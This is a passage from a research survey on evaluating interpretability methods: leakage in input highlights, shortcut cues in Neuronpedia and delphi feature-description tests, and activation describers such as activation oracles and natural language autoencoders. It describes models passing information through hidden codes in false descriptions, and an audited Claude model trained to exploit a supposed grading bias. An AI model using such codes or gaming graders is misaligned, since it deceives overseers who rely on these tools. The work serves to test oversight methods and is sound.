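The average probability given to the true outcome rises from 54.5% to 59.8%, although the evaluator sees less of each application. The explainer achieves this by hiding the low score whenever it suggests the wrong outcome. It also hides first scores above 0.5 for applicants who defaulted. The average logarithm of the probabilities, which the proof uses, rises as well.

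The evaluator in this example is as good as EVAL-X can be, so training on random subsets does not stop the leak. Puli and colleagues' definition does not yet cover this kind of leak, because they left explainers that know the true label to future work.

The remedy is to withhold the label from the explainer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath proved that highlights based on the input alone cannot, on average, predict the label better than the complete input. But a method that explains the class the model *predicted* can still make that class look too likely in particular cases. For example, if a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52% and the highlights include only the notes that point towards death, a doctor who reads only the highlights will overestimate the risk. This problem remains when the true label is hidden, because someone explaining a model usually knows its output. The team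 therefore recommends scoring parts of the input by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the classes, and calls such methods *distribution-aware*.

One study tested seven methods that explain one class at a time on heart traces, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When given the true label, many of these methods highlighted a few parts of the input that predicted the label better than the complete input did. An imperfect evaluator could produce the same result. But the parts highlighted by two distribution-aware methods, which cannot leak on average, outperformed the complete input by much less, which suggests that evaluator error was not the main cause.

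When the methods explained the predicted class instead, distribution-aware methods did better on average for the heart traces and retinal photographs. The older methods did better on the discharge notes, but the difference between LIME (−0.614) and the best distribution-aware method (−0.618) was within the margin of error.

### Work since 2025

The experiments from 2021 to 2024 mostly used small models trained for one task, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the faults still affect new methods and tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to its evaluation because standard insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed pixels.

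The full-stop code has also appeared in a trained model. In a hand-picked example from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the selector highlighted only a full stop in a positive review of a beer's appearance. The researchers also tested how easily such codes arise. They trained a predictor on a randomly selected 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on complete reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised chance patterns. In joint training, the selector could then learn to reproduce those patterns.

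Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an *attacker*, a third model that searches each review for fragments that make the predictor give the wrong answer. The predictor then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can expose the mistake by highlighting a full stop in a negative review, where genuine praise would be harder to find.

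Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, described another code, which arises from the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces unselected parts. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor will learn that zero means "warm". They proved that a selector can omit a switch like temperature, with no loss of accuracy, at least as often as its more common setting occurs. In data where the two settings were equally common, INVASE identified the switch as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

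Their own method replaces unselected values with random draws from the values that the same feature takes elsewhere in the data. It found the switch in every case in a typical run, and in over 99% of cases when the features were strongly correlated. On real credit-card records with artificial labels, it identified the important features better than INVASE in all three tasks with a switch, but did worse in two of the three tasks without one.

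Random replacement rules out leakage only if the altered inputs follow the same distribution as real ones. Independent draws can produce combinations of values that never occur together in real inputs, and a predictor could learn to detect them. A selector could also keep only the values typical of one class, much as Hsia and colleagues chose their words, and so make the altered input resemble that class. The replacement hides the selector's choice from the predictor, but a person looking at the highlights can see which parts were chosen and could learn a code from them.

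## Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Highlights and written reasons explain one output at a time, while a description of a neuron, such as the earlier "text about wine", covers every input the model might receive. If that description is right, the neuron will be active on text about wine and inactive on everything else. A large model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another test them.

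### From a neuron to a score

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as wine and semicolons. Researchers therefore prefer to describe *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activity that they hope each stand for one thing. They usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the nonzero ones. Each position in the list is a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used versions that turn the 2,304 numbers Gemma-2-2B computes for each token into 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. CHIVE tested sparse autoencoders as an aid to predicting behaviour, but this section is about explaining the features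 themselves.

The first language model, the *explainer*, writes the description from passages on which the feature is highly active. The second, the *scorer*, plays the simulator's role. It reads the description and some test passages, and its task takes one of three common forms:

- In *simulation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activity.
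- In *detection*, it reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, it reads passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Developers average these scores over many features to compare explainers and designs of sparse autoencoder.

### Easy negatives

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection with 14 passages per feature. Two are the passages that activate the feature most strongly, two come from a weighted draw that favours strong activation, and ten are random. The score is the share of passages that the scorer classifies correctly.

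A random passage rarely activates any particular feature, so a scorer that always answers "no" will get about 10 of the 14 right, a score of about 71%. Korznikov and colleagues instead used 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, which lowers the score for always answering "no" to 50%.

Both tests pick their negatives at random, so balancing the answers doesn't make the negatives harder. Random passages are rarely near misses, so a description that is too broad, such as the earlier "text about food and drink", can still score well. Similarly, if the positives are mostly the passages that activate a feature most strongly, a feature that responds strongly to wine and weakly to French place names will look like a pure wine feature.

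### Rules that never read the description

A scorer facing easy negatives still has to read the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for test items that can be answered without the description. In three of the four public sources of test items studied, a simple rule could find most or some of the answers from the items' layout alone.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions and past test results. A typical fuzzing test there has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones. The site cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the peak, the token where the feature is most active. For a feature described as "text about wine", the peak might be the word "Rioja", with eight tokens on either side. Across 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, the peak was the ninth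 token, the center of the passage, in 91.3% of activating passages.

The ninth token is therefore marked in nearly all activating passages and almost no non-activating ones. Chen scored a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage, was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had taken the same tests with the descriptions.

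A weakness of this comparison is that Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the scoring code and infer which version the site had used. Using the wrong version would change where the marks fall in non-activating passages. With those marks placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 tests, a margin that could be due to chance.

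The code marks only strongly active tokens in activating passages, but it bases the number of marks in non-activating passages on all tokens with any activity. As a result, non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating passages had 1.9. A rule that counts the marks and ignores their positions answers "yes" when the count differs from the number the code gives non-activating passages.

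| Test items | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The number of marks is unlike a negative's | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | The number of marks is unlike a negative's | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi | The 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | No stored results |

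The Gemma tests, only 27 in total, use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere. This lowered the centre rule's score to 0.552, but the counting rule still worked. Delphi, an open-source scoring tool from the research group EleutherAI, also leaves the peak off-centre by default, though only because its centring switch is reversed. But it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage and in 4.3% of activating ones. Chen also noticed that Delphi shows the explainer 10 of the 50 passages it later uses in the test, so a description could score well by listing words from them.

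SAEBench was the only source without a readable cue. It also centres its passages, but it shows them without marks, so a rule based on marks does not work on them.

### Telling passages apart without knowing the words

The cue in OpenAI's simulation data comes from the choice of passages. For each neuron, the 2023 release mixes passages that activate it strongly with random ones, then computes a single correlation over all tokens. A scorer can do fairly well by recognising the strongly activating passages, even without identifying which words in them activate the neuron.

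Suppose a test has two passages of four tokens each. The neuron's activity is 0, 0, 8, 0 on the first and zero throughout the second. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.38, although it doesn't distinguish the third token from the others in the first passage.

Chen compared three predictors on 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL.

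| Predictor | What it uses | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as published by OpenAI | The description and the text | 0.160 |
| Order rule | The five strongest passages come first in the file | 0.227 |
| Oracle | The true average activity of each passage | 0.288 |

The order rule predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none elsewhere. GPT-4 wasn't shown the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. A real scorer could not use the oracle, because the oracle needs the true activity. Its score of 0.288 is the highest possible for any predictor that makes the same prediction for every token in a passage. GPT-4 scored lower, so its score alone does not show that it could pick out the right words.

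A formula separates the two skills:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here η² is the share of the variation in real activity that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The within-passage correlation, r_w, is computed after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages. The first term is the credit for finding the right tokens, and the second is the credit for telling passages apart. In the example of two passages, η² is 1/7 and the first term is zero, so the whole 0.38 comes from the second.

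Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. Chen used the formula to examine this apparent progress and found that about 0.027 of the lead came from telling passages apart.

### Whether scorers follow the cues

The rules show which cues the test items contain, but the language models may not use them. To check, Chen looked for Neuronpedia items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with no mark in the centre, and rejected all 5 non-activating passages that had one. They were evidently not following the centre rule, at least on these few items.

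The counting rule is harder to dismiss, because the language models tended to be more accurate on features where the rule also did well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The models may have been using the number of marks, or some features may be easier for both the models and the rule.

A scorer trained on such items learns to do without the description. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, 83% of that. On passages without the position cue, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193. Training had a similar effect on Chandak and colleagues' options-only model.

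The cues would do more harm if they changed which features look well described. Chen tested this with Jev on 49 features, using the stored passages and a new set without the position cue. Jev's average score was 0.478 on the stored set and 0.331 on the new one, but it ranked the features similarly on both, with a correlation of 0.732. Its scores on the stored passages correlated less strongly with the centre rule's scores (0.512). Chen had decided beforehand to report harm only if the stored scores matched the centre rule's scores better than they matched Jev's scores on the new set, and so concluded that harm had not been shown.

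That criterion may be too lenient. When Chen applied it to artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it did not detect harm until the centre rule made up 60% of the mixture. It could therefore have missed a smaller distortion of the real ranking.

### Repairs that Chen built and one that exists only on paper

Chen's first repair joined four of Neuronpedia's short passages into a longer one. It failed because each peak, though no longer at the centre of the whole passage, was still at the centre of its own piece. A rule given the starting position of each piece scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev with the descriptions (0.476).

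The second repair worked. Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text, placing the peak at a random position in each activating one. The centre rule then scored 0.003, and the best single position, chosen using the answers, scored 0.015. Both models clearly used the descriptions. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

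Llama's result is less secure than Jev's. A rule that picks the best position for each feature separately, again using the correct answers, averaged 0.171, and Llama outscored it on only 25 of the 49 features. With only ten passages per feature, a rule like this can score that well from accidental patterns.

Anyone repeating this repair has to recompute the feature's activity on the new passages. Chen found that this calculation must include the special marker that opens a text. When activity on the old passages was recomputed, its median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it.

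The new passages still mix activating text with random text, so telling them apart earns some credit. Chen used the formula to measure this cue but did not remove it. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from finding the right tokens within passages.

For the marks in fuzzing tests, Chen derived a repair but did not build it. The best balanced accuracy available to a rule that sees only the marks is

½ × (1 + D)

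where D is the largest gap between the two kinds of passage in how often their marks fit some pattern. If 95% of activating passages and 5% of the others have a mark on the ninth token, and no other pattern separates them better, D is 0.9 and the limit is 0.95. Copying the marks for each non-activating passage from a randomly chosen activating one makes D zero, apart from chance differences in a particular sample. The limit is then 0.5, the same as guessing.

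This proof covers only rules that ignore the text. In a passage about tax law, copied marks will often land on words like "the" and "of", while the marks in activating passages may fall mostly on nouns. A scorer could notice this difference without reading the description, so the repair should be tested with shuffled descriptions before anyone relies on it.

### Accurate descriptions of an untrained model

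Even when a scorer carefully reads a correct description, the score can mislead, because the feature might have nothing to do with what the model learned. Shuffling descriptions won't expose this, since an accurate description of a meaningless feature still fits that feature better than any other description does. To detect the problem, evaluators need a comparison with a model that has learned nothing.

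Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three kinds of random ones: models before training, models with every parameter replaced by random numbers, and models that kept only their trained word representations. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and took fuzzing tests on the descriptions.

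For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively worse in smaller models, such as the 70-million-parameter one. As a further control, the team fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The noise control suggests why random models do so well. A random network produces similar activity each time it sees the same word, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature was active on "papers", and its description correctly named the word. Fresh noise breaks the link between words and activity, so there is no consistent pattern to describe.

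The average scores hid a difference between the trained and random models, which Heap and colleagues found by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased from early layers to later ones, as one would expect if later features represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The team claims that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, but not that they learn nothing.

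Heap and colleagues based their tests on delphi, so the same control also provides some evidence about the fuzzing marks. If their items had mark cues like those Chen found and the scorer followed them, it should have scored well above chance on the noise control too. It didn't, which suggests that the scorer relied mainly on the descriptions, although their version of delphi may have placed the marks differently.

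### Random parts in the sparse autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomized part of the sparse autoencoder. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to a random starting point. In detection tests on 200 features, this version averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The team concludes that a high interpretability score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

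The choice of which part to freeze matters because a description states when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. In the version that scored 0.88, the encoder was free to learn, so it could still find sensible patterns for the explainer to describe. When the team froze the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The score is therefore sensitive to whether the activity pattern is random, but it doesn't test whether the decoder direction represents anything in the model.

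Korznikov and colleagues also say that their random versions "match" full training on other measures, which is a generous reading of their own tests. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of how well the autoencoder rebuilt activations. It was also better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding known concepts and 20 of 30 on editing the model's factual answers. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

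A feature can also be an artifact of one training run, in which case an accurate description of it could reveal more about that run than about the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 several times from different random starts. On average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run. The runs differed because each divided one dominant direction in the activations among different features. When they removed that direction before training, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred in every affected model.

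### Which published comparisons to trust

Small differences in scores between papers are the most doubtful. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions, and compared the effects with those of the autoencoder's design. On Pythia-160M, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. Together, the testing choices had a larger effect than the design on all four measures and for both models.

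Average scores varied less than the scores of individual features. Across four sources of text, average detection scores for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, and average simulation scores from 0.567 to 0.705. A gap of 0.02 between two papers' detection scores could therefore come from their using different text.

Lists of the "most interpretable" features are even less reliable. With a new draw of passages from the same source, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random selections would, in both simulation and detection. A whole ranking can stay roughly in order while the features at the top change, so Chen's rank correlation of 0.732 does not show that these lists are stable. Choosing between two descriptions of the same feature was also unreliable in Chen's data. For 25 to 31% of features, the description that scored better on one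 half of a set of passages scored worse on the other half.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test with several draws of passages before interpreting any difference. They found detection the most stable of the methods and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Chen's results also favour detection, since unmarked passages offer no marks to count. On Neuronpedia's passages without marks, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the right descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

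Comparing scores within one pipeline, on the same items, is safer than comparing them across pipelines, because the same cues can affect both scores. Chen did not show that any published ranking of features was wrong. But a fuzzing score from Neuronpedia means little unless readers can compare it with the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

SAEBench's main finding is that one design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did best on several tests of whether features separate different concepts. This finding depends less on descriptions because those tests measure the features' effects directly. SAEBench also acknowledges that description scores often fail to distinguish between designs. However, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on two of the tests where Matryoshka did well, finding known concepts and editing facts. Matryoshka's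 advantage on the other tests is better evidence, at least until someone runs the same random baselines on them.

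## Scoring text descriptions of a model's activations

Where a feature description covers every input, another group of methods describes the model's state on a single input, at a single point in the text. A second language model, the *describer*, writes the description from the target model's activations. There are four main versions:

- **Patchscopes** needs no training. The researcher takes the activation at the last token of an input and inserts it into a copy of the model that is reading an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is". The copy then completes the sentence.
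- **Latent interpretation tuning** (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about activations. The describer receives the activations of every token in the input, taken from one layer of the target model.
- **Activation oracles** extend LIT with more varied training, including predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.
- **Natural language autoencoders** train the describer together with a *reconstructor*, which has to rebuild the activation from the description.

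Suppose the target model reads "United States", and the describer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. If the describer answers "dollar", the target may have recalled the dollar and the describer may have read this from the activations. Or the describer may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge. Recovering the input like this is called *text inversion*. It tells an overseer nothing new, because the overseer already has the input.

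### What a describer can answer from the input alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested Qwen and Llama on planted hints, measured an input-only baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. In this baseline, the describer saw the question and the original text but no activations. The six sets of questions came from earlier evaluations of Patchscopes and LIT and covered facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. The table gives average accuracy.

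| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the baseline overall. With Llama 3, LIT did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58). The Patchscopes scores are low even though the scoring is generous. The method gives one answer for each layer of the describer that can receive the activation, and an item counts as correct if any of these answers is right. When the team used a single layer and a single answer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 with Llama 3.

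The describer and the target were copies of the same model, so a describer that reads the input text can recall whatever the target recalls. The questions therefore cannot distinguish a describer that reads the target's activations from one that reads the input, and these results do not show that LIT ignores the activations.

The team then checked whether text inversion is possible in practice. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that had no access to the activations. Llama 3 averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, when the reconstructions used every token's activations, but at best about 0.3 when they used a single activation. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for a describer to succeed by inversion, though the experiment can't show that LIT works this way.

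### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of facts about fictional people. They *fine-tuned* (further trained) the target model on biographies and interviews that gave each person a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The describer was not given this material.

The first version used attributes that suited each person's name, so a name could hint at a country. The second shuffled the attributes among the people. The third used invented words for both the names and the attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the right country with Llama 3.

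| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score of 0.72 is weak evidence that it reads the target's memory, because the score falls almost to zero when names no longer give clues about countries. On the shuffled version, the describer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, because it was mostly guessing from the names.

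The scores of zero are harder to interpret, because a describer may be unable to produce an invented word it has never seen. The team therefore trained a describer on a larger set of invented people, whom the target had also learned about. With LIT, this describer named the right attribute 15% to 33% of the time. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, scored 18% to 38%.

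A reverse test casts doubt on even this modest success. The team kept the describer that had learned about the invented people but gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not learned about them. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report, but LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, averaging 27%, compared with 24% when the target did know the facts. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

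*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported better results on its own version of the shuffled test. Its oracles were trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned in training the facts that fine-tuning added. Across three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to about 14% for the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. This is evidence that a describer can read some knowledge from a target's state. However, the fine-tuned models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, so an overseer who wanted these facts would do better to ask the target.

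### Reconstruction as a score

PersonaQA works because the researchers know what they taught the target model. Researchers can score natural language autoencoders without that knowledge, by measuring how accurately the target's activations are reconstructed from the text description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the describer and the reconstructor as copies of the target model. Claude Opus 4.5 first reads passages and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. In initial training, the describer learns to write such guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn them back into activations. Further training then rewards the describer for text that the reconstructor can accurately turn back into activations.

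The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)

An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

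A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the team looked for other evidence. On five tests with known answers, descriptions from three Claude models became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The team acknowledges that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so they can be used to compare autoencoders but don't show what reading activations adds to reading the input.

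The team also tested whether the descriptions carried hidden information in their exact wording. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, which should have ruined the reconstruction if it relied on such information. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

Editing the descriptions provided more direct evidence that their content matters. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then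 gave more odd numbers, as the user had requested. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the words it contained more likely.

The descriptions also made many false claims about the input. Claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

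### High scores from false statements

The initial guesses matter a great deal. One group of researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from Claude's honest guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. Claude then judged how many of each autoencoder's statements were true of the text.

| Starting guesses | FVE before further training | FVE after | True statements before | True statements after |
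|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal version, further training improved the reconstruction but made the statements less accurate.

A few true details may account for most of the score. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each honest guess, which describes those last words, reached an FVE of 0.67.

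The false statements could also work as a code. Suppose a describer writes "this applicant owns a boat" whenever an application shows late payments. The reconstructor can learn that "boat" stands for late payments, and the score will be high even though the description misleads every reader. Paraphrasing would not expose this code, because "this applicant has a yacht" would probably work as well. The checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are therefore good evidence against codes in the wording but weaker evidence against codes in false content.

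The experiment used a small, old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's larger autoencoder makes true statements far more often. Training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When Claude ended every guess with a demand to destroy Carthage, the autoencoder stopped repeating the demand within 100 training steps.

A fully trained autoencoder can also score well without relying on the specific claims in its descriptions. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 such claims from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and changed them, one at a time, to false alternatives. The reconstruction scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes clearly affected it. The true share is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Masking the content words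 ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general gist.

Private codes did appear when Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but the reconstructor still relied on the true claims. Swapping in an independent reconstructor can therefore detect a code that two models have developed together.

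Easy negatives are a problem for this score, as they are for scores of neuron descriptions. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an autoencoder's reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The activation's own description fitted better than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time in 35 tests. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the difference from 50% could be due to chance. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which they often are not.

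Reconstruction has no obvious input-only baseline, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come close to providing one in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations from the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions. A description that only copied a few words of the input would therefore earn most of the score. They also found that, late in training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period while reconstruction was still improving.

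*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Defenders of these tools can reply that a description is useful if it helps auditors find something they would otherwise miss. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a model to have a secret and seeing which tools reveal it.

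One such test uses the word-guessing game Taboo. Each target model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracle to 20 of these models. The prompts did not contain the word and the oracle had not learned the secrets, so it could not easily get the word through text inversion or from its own knowledge. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target model's internals. Across three kinds of secret, the oracle beat every earlier method that used internals, and on two of the three it matched or beat the best prompting method.

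In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

Anthropic ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The model had been trained on invented research claiming that the systems that grade AI answers favour these habits, and it had learned to exploit this supposed bias. An AI auditor without access to the training data had to find the motive behind the habits. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

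This autoencoder began as a copy of the suspect model, so it inherited that model's knowledge of the invented research. The reverse test on PersonaQA showed that a describer can report its own knowledge. This may not matter to an auditor, because the suspect model had the same knowledge, but it weakens the evidence that the describer read the motive from the activations. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not the grading bias, which suggests that the activations did affect the descriptions.

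### Why planted secrets may be easy to read

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave a trace in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens, and translated that difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the text had nothing to do with baking.

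An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can learn to represent cakes all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended material less well.

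Such a trace gives describers an advantage that they may not have with an ordinary model, whose training covers many subjects. Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem by using Taboo models whose training data was 90% general chat, so their result probably doesn't depend on this trace alone. They also tested models trained to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, using training data that was 50% general chat. The oracle helped an investigator identify the subject of these models' training, but usually didn't help the investigator discover that anything was wrong with them.

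Success on planted secrets also did not carry over to the natural behaviours in CHIVE, where neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders improved predictions.

### Tests designed to resist text inversion

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion or to the oracle's own knowledge, and criticises their answers as often too vague to be proved wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded with new training questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations for that part.

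With these questions and other changes, the oracle's score on the team's own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The team also found that the scoring method partly caused one earlier failure. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it nearly always answered "no", but the probabilities behind its answers had an AUROC of 0.83.

One item type in the benchmark takes activations from identical words that followed different texts, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. This shows whether the oracle uses information beyond those words. It does not fully rule out text inversion, since the oracle could be recovering the earlier text from the activations.

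The improved oracles matched linear probes on narrow tasks but never clearly beat them. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model that received the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this result strong evidence. If it held up, they say, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains but would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

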